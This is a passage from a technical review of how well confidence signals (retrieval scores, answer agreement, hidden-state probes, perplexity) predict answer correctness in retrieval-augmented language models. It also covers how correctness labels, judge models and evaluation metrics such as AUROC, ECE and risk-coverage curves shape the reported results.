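These results come from prompts with two passages. As Tian and colleagues raised the number to ten, the signals available before the answer became less accurate and answer perplexity became more accurate. With ten passages, the full combination was barely better than perplexity alone. Retrieval scores are therefore probably less useful for ten-passage prompts than the table suggests.

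They also tried to predict how much the documents improved an answer over the model's answer without them, which was harder. With E5, the search signals reached a correlation of 0.216, answer perplexity 0.147 and the two together 0.251. Perplexity can be low because the passages helped or because the model could already answer without them, and it doesn't distinguish the two cases.

### Agreement, similarity and length

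Many commercial models don't expose token probabilities, so Kamthan sampled three answers and measured certainty as the share that matched the most common one. With Claude Haiku, this signal had an AUROC of 0.769 on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one passage, and 0.776 on TriviaQA. That is a good result for a signal that can take only three values. With Llama 3.2 3B, its AUROC was 0.651. For the small Qwen model, which exposes token probabilities, the average token probability had an AUROC of 0.607. Kamthan concludes that certainty is more informative in more capable models, but the Qwen figure comes from a different signal, which weakens the comparison.

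Kamthan also compared the embeddings of answers and retrieved passages to test whether answers that resemble the passages are more often right. For Claude Haiku they were less often right, with AUROCs of 0.353 and 0.374. Kamthan suggests that a two-word answer and a long passage are too different in length to compare, but that would explain an uninformative signal, with an AUROC near 0.5, and not a reversed one. The marking may be responsible, because it required an exact match. It counted "Wichita, Kansas" as wrong where the reference was "Wichita", and longer answers like this probably resemble a passage more.

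The final confidence score weighted certainty at 0.7, the spread of retrieval scores at 0.25 and similarity at 0.05. Its AUROC was lower than that of certainty alone in all four tests, for example 0.682 compared with 0.769 for Claude Haiku on HotpotQA. The comparison is rough because extra rounds of search may have changed some answers between the two measurements, but it is still a reason to avoid setting weights by hand. Tian and colleagues' regression benefited from weak signals because it learned their weights from data.

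Answer length can be informative. Perez-Beltrachini and Lapata sampled ten answers to each question and averaged their word counts. For Mistral 7B on PopQA, this average had an AUROC of 0.81 on development questions, compared with 0.76 for semantic entropy. Refusals probably explain part of this result. The prompt asked for short answers, but a model that finds nothing useful in the passages may write a sentence such as "This information is not available in the text", which the researchers counted as wrong. Length then separates refusals from attempts, though a developer could identify refusals more simply by reading the text. Length is less helpful for detecting a wrong answer when that answer is a short name.

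### The model's internal state

Hidden states contain more information than the final probabilities. Liu and colleagues compared several ways to use them, each with a random forest as the classifier. One was the probe on the hidden state at the first answer token. Another was the logit lens, which converts an earlier layer's hidden state into next-token probabilities as though it came from the last layer. For every layer, they computed the spread of these probabilities, and the rank and probability of the token that the model went on to choose.

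On TriviaQA without documents, the logit-lens features had AUROCs between 0.75 and 0.85 across the six models, compared with 0.62 to 0.77 for the hidden state at the best layer. On MMLU, the logit-lens features had AUROCs between 0.71 and 0.94, and the hidden state between 0.58 and 0.74. The most important single features came from the last layer, but a forest using only the earlier layers beat one using only the last. The output probabilities therefore omit some of what the model has computed about the question.

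A third measure was how much the feed-forward parts of each layer, which store much of what a model learned in training, changed these probabilities. Its AUROC was above 0.71 for every model on TriviaQA but below 0.56 for every model tested on MMLU. How well a signal works can therefore depend on the format of the question.

Liu and colleagues also checked whether internal measurements distinguish a document from a copy with a planted error. Their score rises when the answer's hidden states resemble the passages that the model attended to, and falls when the model relies more on its training. The score was higher for the original document in 79% of cases, averaged over four models. The model's stated confidence was higher for the original in only about 20% of cases, but ties counted as failures, so this is not necessarily worse than guessing. A live system could not make this comparison because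 it has only one version of the document.

The classifier in *Towards Dependable Retrieval-Augmented Generation Using Factual Confidence Prediction* uses the model's attention weights, which determine how much the model draws on each earlier part of its text. Its input is the weight each retrieved passage received while the model wrote its answer. It excludes the weights on instructions and other parts of the prompt because they could distort its predictions.

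### Is a simple probe enough?

The random forest may have made Liu and colleagues' hidden-state probe less accurate. Each decision in a tree uses one number, whereas the useful information appears to be spread thinly over many. Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, studied how this information is arranged in three open models with seven to eight billion parameters, using three datasets. They calculated the difference between the average hidden state of the factual answers and that of the false ones. This difference defines a direction in the space of hidden states, and a new answer's score is its position along that direction.

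This one direction gave an average AUROC of 0.834. When the researchers removed it from the hidden states, a classifier trained on what remained scored 0.499, no better than chance. The best simple method was regularised logistic regression, a linear layer much like Ko and colleagues' but trained with a penalty on large weights. Without the penalty, a probe with about 4,000 weights can fit coincidences in its training data. Logistic regression reached 0.952, and none of twelve more elaborate designs did better. A small neural network, which can learn curved boundaries between right and wrong answers, came within 0.002 of that score.

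The choice of layer made a larger difference. The same kind of probe scored 0.918 on the last layer and 0.941 on the middle one. If that pattern holds for GrowOVER, using a single linear layer reduced the performance of Ko and colleagues' classifier only a little, and attaching it to the last hidden state reduced it somewhat more.

A large caveat is that Lee and colleagues used paired examples, in which the language model only reads right and wrong answers that already exist. This controls for differences in how a model writes when it is right and when it is wrong, but a deployed classifier has to judge what the model itself writes. In a small test on 817 TruthfulQA examples, the researchers applied the direction from the paired data to answers that Qwen2.5 7B had produced, and the AUROC was 0.477. The direction that separated right from wrong in the model's own answers was almost perpendicular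 to the direction from the paired data.

That failure shows that a simple probe trained on prewritten answers may not transfer to a model's own answers, not that simple probes are inadequate for them. The directions also differed between the three datasets. A developer would probably gain more from labelling the model's answers to the kinds of questions the system will receive than from designing a more complex probe. But 0.952 is no guide to the accuracy to expect, because Liu and colleagues' probes, which were trained on models' own answers, scored much lower.

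### When each signal arrives and what it costs

Perez-Beltrachini and Lapata counted the model runs that several of these signals require. For ten samples and five passages, and with the other signals added, the comparison looks like this:

| Signal | Available | Access needed | Extra computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question type, subject, length | before the search | question text | almost none |
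| Retrieval scores, similarity among passages | after the search | search component | almost none |
| Passage utility | after the search | passages and a trained model | 5 runs of a small model |
| Hidden state of the prompt | before the first word of the answer | model internals and labels | almost none |
| Perplexity | after the answer | token probabilities | almost none |
| Semantic entropy | after ten more answers | answer text, and token probabilities in the full version | 10 runs of the language model, 45 comparisons |
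| P(True) | after ten more answers | probability of the word "true" | 10 runs, and one with a very long prompt |

Some signals are available before the system generates an answer, so if passage utility is low, it can search again first. Predictions are more accurate when they also use the answer. In Tian and colleagues' tests with E5, the best combination of signals available before generation had a correlation of 0.309, compared with 0.399 for the best one available afterwards.

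Running a model more times per question does not always help much. Kamath and colleagues also tried running BERT 30 times per question with random parts of the network switched off, then averaging the probabilities. Coverage at 80% accuracy rose to 57.5%, compared with 56.1% for the random forest, which needed a single run. For Claude Haiku, Kamthan estimated that 200 questions with ten passages each, sampled three times, cost about $0.86. Two of every three calls were made only to measure agreement, at a cost of about 0.3 cents per question. At the same prices, a service with a million questions a day would pay almost $3,000 daily for these extra calls.

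## Who decides whether an answer was correct?

Researchers train a certainty classifier to predict correctness labels, then test it by comparing its predictions with correctness labels. A labelling error in the test data changes the reported accuracy without changing the classifier. Most researchers produce the labels by having a language model answer questions and comparing its answers with references, but Ko and colleagues inferred their training labels from the kind of question and passage.

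### Ways to mark an answer

Exact match is the strictest method. It accepts an answer only if it is the same as a reference, usually ignoring capitals and punctuation. F1 gives partial credit. It combines precision, the share of the answer's words that appear in the reference, with recall, the share of the reference's words that appear in the answer:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)  (5)

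Suppose the reference is "John Ford" and the model answers "John Ford directed Stagecoach, which United Artists released in 1939." Only two of the answer's ten words are in the reference, so precision is 0.2. Recall is 1, and F1 is 0.33.

| Answer | Correct? | Exact match | F1 | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| John Ford | yes | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| John Ford directed Stagecoach, which United Artists released in 1939 | yes | 0 | 0.33 | 1.00 |
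| John Huston | no | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| John Ford or Howard Hawks | undecided | 0 | 0.57 | 1.00 |

Researchers turn F1 into a label by choosing a cut-off. No cut-off both accepts the long correct answer and rejects "John Huston", a different director with the same first name. Recall separates those two answers, but it also gives a full score to an answer that names two directors.

ROUGE-L works like F1 but requires the shared words to come in the same order, which makes no difference in these examples. BLEU counts shared runs of up to four words. Without an adjustment for short texts, it gives zero to every answer when the reference has only two words, even to "John Ford".

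Embedding similarity helps with paraphrases, but different answers, such as the names of two directors of westerns, may also have similar embeddings. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) compared several scores with a judge model's verdicts on answers from Llama 3.1 8B. BERTScore, which matches words by their embeddings, separated the answers that the judge accepted from the rest with an AUROC of 0.769, better than BLEU (0.624) but worse than ROUGE (0.878).

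A judge is a language model that receives the question, the reference and the answer, and decides whether the answer is right. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (Feng, Zhang and Chen, 2026) compared judges with older methods on 384 answers from systems such as ChatGPT. Two people had looked up the facts and marked each answer independently, and a third settled their disagreements.

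| Marking method | Credit lost by correct answers | Credit given to wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 82% | 1% |
| F1 | 67% | 7% |
| Answer contains a reference | 28% | 6% |
| BEM, a small model trained to compare answers | 15% | 40% |
| Judge with references | 20% | 3% |
| Judge with references and retrieved facts | 8% | 7% |

Human marking is the usual standard for comparison, but people make mistakes. Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, trained 18 annotators to check answers against documents, some very long. A single annotator was right about 77% of the time, and two who agreed were right 89% of the time. The researchers therefore collected up to six marks per item.

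### Changing only the labels

Santilli and colleagues tested how much conclusions about certainty signals depend on how answers are marked. They had four open models (Falcon 7B, Qwen2.5 7B and two versions of Mistral 7B) answer questions from TriviaQA, Natural Questions, SQuAD and SimpleQA, each in one brief but complete sentence. They then measured the uncertainty of the answers with eight methods, including sequence probability, perplexity, semantic entropy and probes.

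For each method, they calculated AUROC with seven correctness functions. Three measured word overlap (ROUGE-1, ROUGE-L and the F1 used for SQuAD) and two measured embedding similarity (BERTScore and SentenceBERT). The other two were judges. AlignScore is a small model trained to check whether texts are consistent, and Qwen2.5 72B was prompted to mark the answers.

The answers and their certainty scores stayed the same, but the ranking of the methods changed with the correctness labels. Sequence probability, perplexity and the probes changed position a great deal. The researchers also tested answer length alone as a signal. It did well against the other methods when overlap or embedding scores supplied the labels, but came last when either judge supplied them.

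To find out which labels to trust, Santilli and colleagues had four people mark each of 450 answers from Qwen2.5 7B. The two judges agreed with these annotators most closely, followed by ROUGE-L recall with a cut-off of 1, which requires an answer to contain every word of the reference. Some of the other scores agreed with the annotators no better than chance, because a badly chosen cut-off gave nearly every answer the same label. Published cut-offs for ROUGE-L ranged from 0.1 to 1.0. The annotators had to compare each answer with the reference and ignore their own knowledge, so this test doesn't measure how well the judges handle faulty references.

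A researcher who can choose the labels can make a favoured method look better. In *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods*, Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025) tested a method that scores an answer by the probability of its least likely token. It ranked among the top three methods in 12.5% of comparisons when they averaged over several judges, and in 50% when they picked the correctness function that favoured it most each time.

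### Random errors and shared errors

Random labelling errors would not normally reorder the methods. AUROC depends on how a signal ranks pairs of answers, one correct and one wrong. Suppose a signal's true AUROC is 0.80, half the answers are correct, and 10% of the labels are wrong for reasons unrelated to the signal. Take one answer labelled right and one labelled wrong:

- There is an 81% chance that both labels are accurate. The signal then ranks the pair correctly 80% of the time.
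- There is an 18% chance that exactly one label is wrong. The two answers are then both right or both wrong, so the signal agrees with the labels 50% of the time.
- There is a 1% chance that both labels are wrong. The signal then agrees with them only 20% of the time.

The measured AUROC is 0.81 × 0.80 + 0.18 × 0.50 + 0.01 × 0.20 = 0.74. Ielanskyi and colleagues write this as a formula, where p is the share of labels that are wrong:

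measured AUROC = true AUROC × (1 − 2p) + p  (6)

If 80% of the answers are correct instead of half, Santilli and colleagues' more general derivation gives a measured AUROC of 0.70. In either case, every signal's AUROC moves towards 0.5 by the same proportion, so the better signal still has the higher AUROC, apart from sampling noise.

Labelling errors that share a cause with the signal behave differently, and can make a useless signal look informative. Suppose there are 60 correct answers and 40 wrong ones, and half of each group are long. A signal that ranks short answers above long ones has a true AUROC of 0.5. If an overlap score then marks the 30 long correct answers as wrong, all 30 answers labelled right are short, while 50 of the 70 labelled wrong are long. Counting ties as half, the measured AUROC is 0.86. A signal that ranks long answers above short ones would get 0.14 from the same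 labels.

Sequence probability has this problem in practice because it falls with every extra token, and F1 falls with every extra word that isn't in the reference. Santilli and colleagues suggest that unusual words, like length, could affect both measures by raising a model's uncertainty and reducing the overlap with the reference.

The size of the distortion varies. In *The Illusion of Progress*, perplexity had an AUROC of 0.852 for Mistral 7B on Natural Questions with ROUGE-L labels, but 0.584 with labels from GPT-4o mini. For Llama 3.1 8B on the same questions, the figures were 0.709 and 0.700. The researchers also duplicated sentences in Mistral's answers, which adds words but no facts. After four repetitions, the measured AUROC rose from 0.852 to 0.964.

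In this paper, answer length still had some value for predicting which answers the judge would mark correct, unlike in Santilli and colleagues' tests. For Mistral, the average length of ten sampled answers had an AUROC of 0.713, close to semantic entropy at 0.732 and above perplexity at 0.635. Answers the judge marked wrong tended to be longer, perhaps partly because refusals counted as wrong. A good result for length therefore doesn't prove that the labels are faulty.

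Biased labels can also lead a developer to reject correct answers. Feng and colleagues used exact-match labels to choose between a model's stated confidence and several adjusted versions of it. On 141 test answers, the chosen versions did better than the stated confidence when judged by exact match, but worse when judged by human labels. At a threshold of 0.8, the chosen versions accepted 57 fewer correct answers per 100 and rejected only 8 more wrong ones. Exact match marked 42% of the correct answers wrong, so it favoured versions that gave those answers less confidence. When the researchers repeated the test on new questions, the loss was much smaller and could have been due to chance.

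### Can a language model do the marking?

Judges can recognise a paraphrase and ignore extra words, and they cost much less than human annotators. On short factual answers, they often agree with people. In *Why Don't You Know?* (2026), a judge agreed with a human annotator on 98% of answers to questions with a single correct answer. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) also found a judge adequate for short answers in a small check, but correctness was much harder to determine for long ones.

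The remaining errors tend to be correct answers marked wrong. In *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026), GPT-5 mini agreed with human labels on 95.3% of 1,853 answers. It accepted fewer than 1% of the wrong answers but rejected 8.5% of the correct ones, typically because they were hedged or incomplete. These labels would make a classifier that treats hedging words as a sign of uncertainty look better than it is, because some of the hedged answers marked wrong were correct.

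The wording of the marking prompt also affects the labels. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between asking whether the reference supports everything in an answer and asking whether the answer is factually correct. The two questions give different results for "John Ford directed Stagecoach, which United Artists released in 1939", because the reference doesn't mention the studio or the year. The researchers tested seven judges on 900 answers that a person had marked for factual correctness. Asking about correctness brought the labels closer to the human ones for most combinations of judge and answering model, mainly because the judge rejected fewer correct answers. Asking about support may therefore bring back the bias against long answers.

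References can be incomplete or out of date, and a judge that relies on them has the same gaps. Feng and colleagues therefore accepted answers that matched a reference and checked the others against facts from Wikipedia. They searched with the question alone, so a wrong answer could not influence the evidence. The last row of the earlier table shows the results of this method, which cost about four times as much as an ordinary judge. But if the judge retrieved the altered Stagecoach page, it could mark "Howard Hawks" as correct for the same reason the answering model gave that name.

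A judge may also disregard a reference that conflicts with its training. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, replaced reference answers with other names and told judges to mark answers against the new references. With random replacements on Natural Questions, Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy as a judge fell from 97.6% to 64.2%. With plausible replacements, which are more like a real change in the facts, it fell only from 96.3% to 92.8%. GPT-5 lost less than three points in either case. The problem could still affect questions about recent changes. If the judge and the answering model both learned that Hun Sen was prime minister of Cambodia, the model could give his name with high certainty and the judge could mark it correct despite the updated reference.

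Chen and colleagues measured what happens when a judge's errors match a detector's. They used a commercial model as the judge, and its labels matched human labels 74.9% of the time. They then tested several detectors against both sets of labels. A detector that prompted Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a few worked examples was 93.0% accurate on the judge's labels but 73.8% accurate on the human ones. A Mistral 7B detector fine-tuned on human labels scored 68.5% on the judge's labels and 72.7% on the human ones. The Claude detector used much the same prompt as the judge, so the gap between its two scores is close to a worst case. A similar problem would arise if a developer tested P(True), a model's estimate of the probability that its own answer is right, against labels from the same model.

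Using several judges reduces random variation. With a single judge, Ielanskyi and colleagues found that the standard deviation of a measured AUROC could reach 0.04, and four different judges roughly halved it. But averaging does not remove errors that the judges share. If k judges' errors have an average correlation of r, they are worth about this many independent judges:

effective number = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)  (7)

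Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 among ten judges, which makes them equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones, and all nine were wrong on the same 5.1% of items.

The evidence supports using judges rather than word overlap for short answers, provided that people mark a sample to check the judges. Human labels are most valuable in the test set. When Chen and colleagues trained the Mistral detector on the judge's labels instead of human ones, its accuracy on human test labels fell only from 72.7% to 70.1%. By contrast, testing the Claude detector on the judge's labels had inflated its accuracy by 19 points.

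### A new model needs new labels

A correctness label applies to a particular answer, and another model may answer the same question differently. Valjakka and colleagues gave 300 questions to three models. Gemma 2 9B was wrong in 38% of its answers, Llama 3 8B in 45% and Mistral 7B in 51%. Labels from Gemma's answers would therefore be wrong for many of Mistral's.

The same is true when models answer from documents. *Grounding Probes* (Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski, 2026) used a collection of six models' answers to the same prompts. The share of answers with content that the documents did not support ranged from 9.3% for GPT-4 to 55.8% for Mistral 7B.

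A probe on the answering model's hidden states is also hard to reuse on a new model, whose hidden states have different meanings and perhaps a different length. Rathmayr and colleagues avoided this by having a separate model read every finished answer and training the probe on that model's hidden states. When they left one of the six answering models out of training, the probe's AUROC on the omitted model's answers fell by at most about 0.02. Such a classifier may not need retraining for each new model, but a developer still needs labels for the new model's answers to test whether the classifier works on them.

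*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that a judge's error rates can differ between the models it grades, so checking the judge on one model's answers isn't enough. If a researcher measures these rates once and applies the same correction to every model, a comparison can favor the worse model while appearing highly certain.

### Keeping training and test data apart

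One of Rathmayr and colleagues' probes, trained without strong limits on its weights, nearly memorised its training examples. Its AUROC was 0.9995 on the training data and 0.80 on the test data. If test questions also appear in the training data, memorisation will inflate the test score.

If a researcher samples several answers to each question and splits them at random into training and test sets, answers to the same question can easily end up in both. A probe that reads only the prompt, like Ko and colleagues', has the same input for all of them. If nine of ten answers are in the training set, the probe can predict whether the tenth is correct by memorizing the labels of the other nine. All answers to a question should therefore go in the same set.

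Different questions about the same article can cause a milder version of the problem. "Who directed Stagecoach?" and "Who starred in Stagecoach?" may retrieve the same passages, and a model that knows one answer is more likely to know the other. A classifier could learn that the model usually answers questions about this film correctly, which wouldn't help with articles the classifier hasn't seen. When Chen and colleagues divided their training data, they kept answers that used the same source text in the same part.

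The leak is sometimes small. Rathmayr and colleagues had answers from six models to each prompt, so when they left one model out of training, its test prompts still appeared there with the other five models' answers. Leaving the model out changed the average AUROC by at most 0.004 compared with training on all six. When they also kept those prompts out of training, leaving out the model lowered the average by 0.003, so the shared prompts seem to have made little difference. However, their probe read only the words of the response, which differed between models, so it had less to memorize than a probe that reads the prompt.

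The safest order is to assign articles to training or test first, then write or select the questions, and then generate the answers. The researcher needs a third group of articles for choosing the layer, the cut-off and other settings, because choosing them on the test set makes the result look better than it is. Feng and colleagues also fixed every prediction and choice before the annotators marked the test answers, so the human labels could not influence either.

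## What does an accuracy figure tell us?

Suppose a language model answers 1,000 questions and gets 700 of them right. A certainty classifier trusts 600 of the answers, including 510 of the correct ones, and rejects the other 400. The classifier's accuracy is the share of its verdicts that match the correctness labels. The classifier rightly trusts 510 answers and rightly rejects 210, so its accuracy is 72%.

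Trusting every answer would score 70%, so the classifier seems to add only two points. But the answers it trusted are correct 85% of the time, and the ones it rejected only 47.5% of the time, which is a large difference. The table of outcomes shows how both can be true:

| | Correct answers | Wrong answers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted | 510 | 90 | 600 |
| Rejected | 190 | 210 | 400 |
| Total | 700 | 300 | 1,000 |

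The true-positive rate is the share of correct answers that the classifier trusts, 510 / 700 = 0.73. The false-positive rate is the share of wrong answers that it trusts, 90 / 300 = 0.30. If the verdicts had nothing to do with correctness, the two rates would be equal, apart from chance. Balanced accuracy averages the classifier's success on correct answers and its success on wrong ones:

balanced accuracy = (true-positive rate + 1 − false-positive rate) / 2 = 0.71  (8)

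Trusting everything gets 0.5 on this measure, and so does rejecting everything.

Ordinary accuracy depends on the base rate, the share of all answers that are correct. The next table keeps the classifier's two rates fixed and changes only how often the language model is right:

| Base rate | Classifier's accuracy | Accuracy of the best fixed verdict | Correct among trusted answers |
|---|---|---|---|
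| 40% | 71% | 60% (reject everything) | 62% |
| 70% | 72% | 70% (trust everything) | 85% |
| 90% | 73% | 90% (trust everything) | 96% |

The classifier distinguishes right answers from wrong ones equally well in all three rows, and its accuracy hardly changes. But its accuracy is 11 points higher than that of the best fixed verdict in the top row and 17 points lower in the bottom row. Readers therefore need the base rate to tell whether a classifier with a given accuracy does better than the best fixed verdict.

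Accuracy also gives both kinds of mistake equal weight. Compared with trusting everything, the classifier in the example withholds 190 right answers and avoids showing 210 wrong ones, a net gain of 20. But if withholding a right answer does one unit of harm and showing a wrong one does five, trusting everything does 1,500 units of harm, rejecting everything does 700, and following the classifier does 5 × 90 + 190 = 640. The classifier is then far better than trusting everything, although its accuracy is still 72%.

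### Measures of ranking

Suppose the verdicts in the example come from a threshold on a score with four possible values:

| Score | Answers | Correct | Coverage if trusted down to this score | Error among trusted answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 200 | 190 | 20% | 5% |
| 0.80 | 400 | 320 | 60% | 15% |
| 0.60 | 200 | 120 | 80% | 21% |
| 0.35 | 200 | 70 | 100% | 30% |

A threshold of 0.80 reproduces the original verdicts. AUROC needs no threshold, because it compares every correct answer with every wrong one. The 700 correct and 300 wrong answers form 210,000 pairs. The correct answer has the higher score in 137,900 of them, and the scores tie in another 46,200. Counting ties as half gives an AUROC of 0.77. Treating the original verdicts as a score with two values would give 0.71, the same as their balanced accuracy.

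AUROC compares pairs of one correct and one wrong answer, so it doesn't depend on the base rate. It suits a developer choosing between signals before knowing where the threshold will be. But it gives pairs near the bottom of the ranking the same weight as pairs near the top, and a cautious system uses only the top.

The risk-coverage curve plots the last two columns of the table against each other. It keeps apart two quantities that accuracy mixes, which *Calibrated Selective Fact-Checking via Evidence Chain Evaluation* (2026) describes as how often a system answers and how accurate it is when it does. A developer can read an operating point off the curve in either direction:

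- If the budget fixes the coverage, the question is how accurate the trusted answers are. A service with enough staff to check a fifth of its answers by hand would trust the other 80%, and 79% of those would be correct. *ChainUQ* (2026) reports the error rate at 90% coverage, which in this example is 26% if the system breaks ties at random.
- If a customer or regulator fixes the error rate, the question is how many answers the system can still give. *Knowing When to Answer* (2026) reports the highest coverage at error rates of 1%, 5%, 10% and 20%. In the example these are 0%, 20%, 20% and 60%.

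The area under the risk-coverage curve, or AURC, averages the error rate over all levels of coverage, so lower is better. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) calls it a popular summary of selective answering. It helps compare signals when the level of coverage has not been chosen. With tied answers in random order, the example has an AURC of 0.146. A useless score would get 0.30, the overall error rate. A perfect score would still get 0.050, because a system that trusts more than 70% of the answers must include wrong ones.

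Both limits depend on the base rate, so AURCs from different language models are hard to compare directly. One remedy is to subtract the perfect score, which leaves an excess of about 0.10 in the example. Another is the prediction rejection ratio, which *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) lists among its measures. This ratio is 0 for random rejection, 1 for perfect rejection, and 0.62 in the example.

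### Scores as probabilities

These measures use only the order of the scores, not their size. The size matters when a system shows the score to users, or when it accepts an answer only if its probability of being correct is above a threshold based on how harmful a mistake would be.

Expected calibration error (ECE) checks whether the scores match observed frequencies. The researcher sorts the answers into bins by score, often ten of equal width, and compares the average score in each bin with the share of correct answers:

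ECE = sum over bins of (answers in bin / all answers) × |share correct − average score|  (9)

The Brier score is the average squared distance between the score and the outcome, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one:

Brier score = (1/N) × sum over answers of (score − outcome)²  (10)

Lower is better for both. An answer with a score of 0.95 adds 0.0025 to the Brier sum if it is correct and 0.9025 if it is wrong. The Brier score therefore rewards both calibration and scores that separate right answers from wrong ones. It suits a developer who needs usable probabilities and a single number for comparing methods.

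Four ways of scoring the same 1,000 answers show how far the measures can disagree:

| Score | AUROC | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The four values above | 0.77 | 0 | 0.17 |
| Same order, but 0.99, 0.95, 0.90 and 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.22 | 0.23 |
| 0.70 for every answer | 0.50 | 0 | 0.21 |
| 0.30 for every correct answer, 0.10 for every wrong one | 1.00 | 0.52 | 0.35 |

The score in the bottom row ranks the answers perfectly but is badly calibrated. A developer who read it as a probability and trusted only answers above 0.5 would reject all of them. A threshold of 0.2 would accept all 700 correct answers and no incorrect ones. The constant score of 0.70 is perfectly calibrated but useless for choosing between answers.

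Poor calibration is usually easier to fix than poor ranking. With a few hundred labelled answers, a developer can fit a function that maps raw scores to observed frequencies. If the function preserves the order of the scores, AUROC stays the same, so a score that ranks badly will still rank badly. Changes to a language model can also affect calibration and ranking differently. Tao and colleagues found that models in reasoning mode, which work through a problem before answering, were much better calibrated but only modestly better at ranking their answers. Some accurate models, such as GPT-4.1, were poorly calibrated.

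### Good figures from a score that ignores the answer

Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Enough*, simulated 100,000 questions with ten answers each. They gave every question a random difficulty between 0 and 1, and made each answer correct with a probability of one minus the difficulty. They then tested several artificial scores:

| Artificial score | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
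|---|---|---|---|
| Actual correctness | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| One minus the question's difficulty | 0.01 | 0.17 | 0.83 |
| 1 or 0 at random, with 1 more likely for easy questions | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| 0.5 for every answer | 0.00 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

The difficulty score does well on all three measures, but it gives the same value to all ten answers to a question. It can help a system decide which questions to attempt, but not which answer to choose for a given question. AUROC doesn't show this because nearly all the pairs it compares are answers to different questions.

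Xia and colleagues therefore added measures that require no correctness labels. Robustness is high if the confidence in an answer stays the same when the prompt has different wording. Sensitivity is high if the confidence changes when the answer has a different meaning. They tested five methods on nine language models, from OLMo 7B to GPT-4o, with questions from four datasets. These are the averages over the models:

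| Method | AUROC | ECE | Brier score | Robustness | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random numbers | 0.489 | 0.262 | 0.337 | 0.728 | 0.091 |
| Token probability | 0.729 | 0.280 | 0.287 | 0.916 | 0.194 |
| Rescaled probability | 0.766 | 0.162 | 0.239 | 0.984 | 0.045 |
| Stated confidence | 0.629 | 0.384 | 0.382 | 0.904 | 0.065 |
| P(True) | 0.774 | 0.256 | 0.276 | 0.939 | 0.229 |
| Small classifier that reads question and answer | 0.754 | 0.117 | 0.211 | 0.987 | 0.072 |

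Stated confidence ranked the answers better than chance, but its numbers were so high that its ECE and Brier score were worse than those of random numbers. P(True) had the best AUROC but was sensitive to the wording of the prompt, which moved it between 0.38 and 1.00 on one question to GPT-4o. A score that is stable across wordings can still be poor. Mistral's stated confidence in a wrong answer about who won a dance contest stayed between 0.80 and 1.00 under every wording.

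The new measures also have a weakness, because they depend on how widely a method spreads its scores. Rescaling squeezed the probabilities into a narrow range, which by itself makes a score look more robust and less sensitive. The rescaled probability's low sensitivity is therefore weak evidence that it doesn't depend on the answer. The evidence is somewhat better for the small classifier, since training could have made it rely mainly on the question, but its scores may also have a narrow range.

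### Does a threshold keep its promise?

A developer chooses a threshold on one set of answers and then applies it to others. Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, measured how closely the error rate on the new answers matches the target. For targets from 5% to 30%, they used about 150 questions to find the threshold that let them trust the most answers without exceeding the target error rate, then applied it to about 150 other questions. Target calibration error is the average gap between the target and the actual error rate across these targets.

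They tested four open models with three to eight billion parameters on trivia and two sets of medical or biomedical questions. The signals included semantic entropy, a probe that predicts correctness from the hidden state before the answer, and a logistic regression that combines the two. On trivia, the best signal depended on the model. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.884 for Llama 3.2 3B, compared with 0.813 for the probe, but for Qwen3 4B the probe had the higher AUROC, 0.888 compared with 0.844. Many of Qwen's answers had an entropy of zero, including wrong ones, and the probe could still separate some of the right answers in this group from the wrong ones. The combination had an AUROC of 0.910 for Qwen.

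Better ranking did not always bring better control of errors. These are the results for Qwen3 4B on BioASQ, the biomedical set:

| Signal | AUROC | Target calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Length-adjusted token probability | 0.663 | 0.260 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.717 | 0.197 |
| Probe | 0.709 | 0.389 |
| Probe and semantic entropy | 0.722 | 0.389 |

The combination had the highest AUROC, yet its error rate differed from the target by an average of 39 percentage points (0.389). However, when a threshold rejects every answer, Phillips and colleagues use the model's overall error rate in place of the missing one. Qwen was wrong on about 60% of these questions, so a system that rejected every answer at every target would have an average difference of about 0.42. Much of the 0.389 may therefore come from thresholds that reject every answer, which is inconvenient but not dangerous. The figure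 is also imprecise because there were so few test questions, with a standard deviation of 0.137 when the researchers resampled the data.

Across all models and datasets, adding the probe to an entropy signal usually improved both measures. The two measures still disagree in the trivia averages, where semantic entropy ranked answers better than the probe (0.826 against 0.801) but missed its targets by more (8.4 points against 6.1). A developer who has promised a particular error rate should measure it directly on new questions and report coverage beside it.

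Phillips and colleagues also report the area under the precision-recall curve, which *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* describes as preferable to AUROC on imbalanced data. Precision is the share of flagged answers that are wrong, and recall is the share of wrong answers that the system flags. The measure suits a team that searches for rare errors and has limited time for false alarms. But a useless score gets an area equal to the overall error rate, so each figure needs the error rate beside it. Semantic entropy averaged 0.880 on the harder medical set, where the models were wrong on about 79% of questions, and 0.732 on trivia, where they were wrong on about 39%. Its gain over a useless score was therefore larger on trivia (about 0.34) than on medicine (about 0.09), despite the lower area.

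### Scores with only a few values

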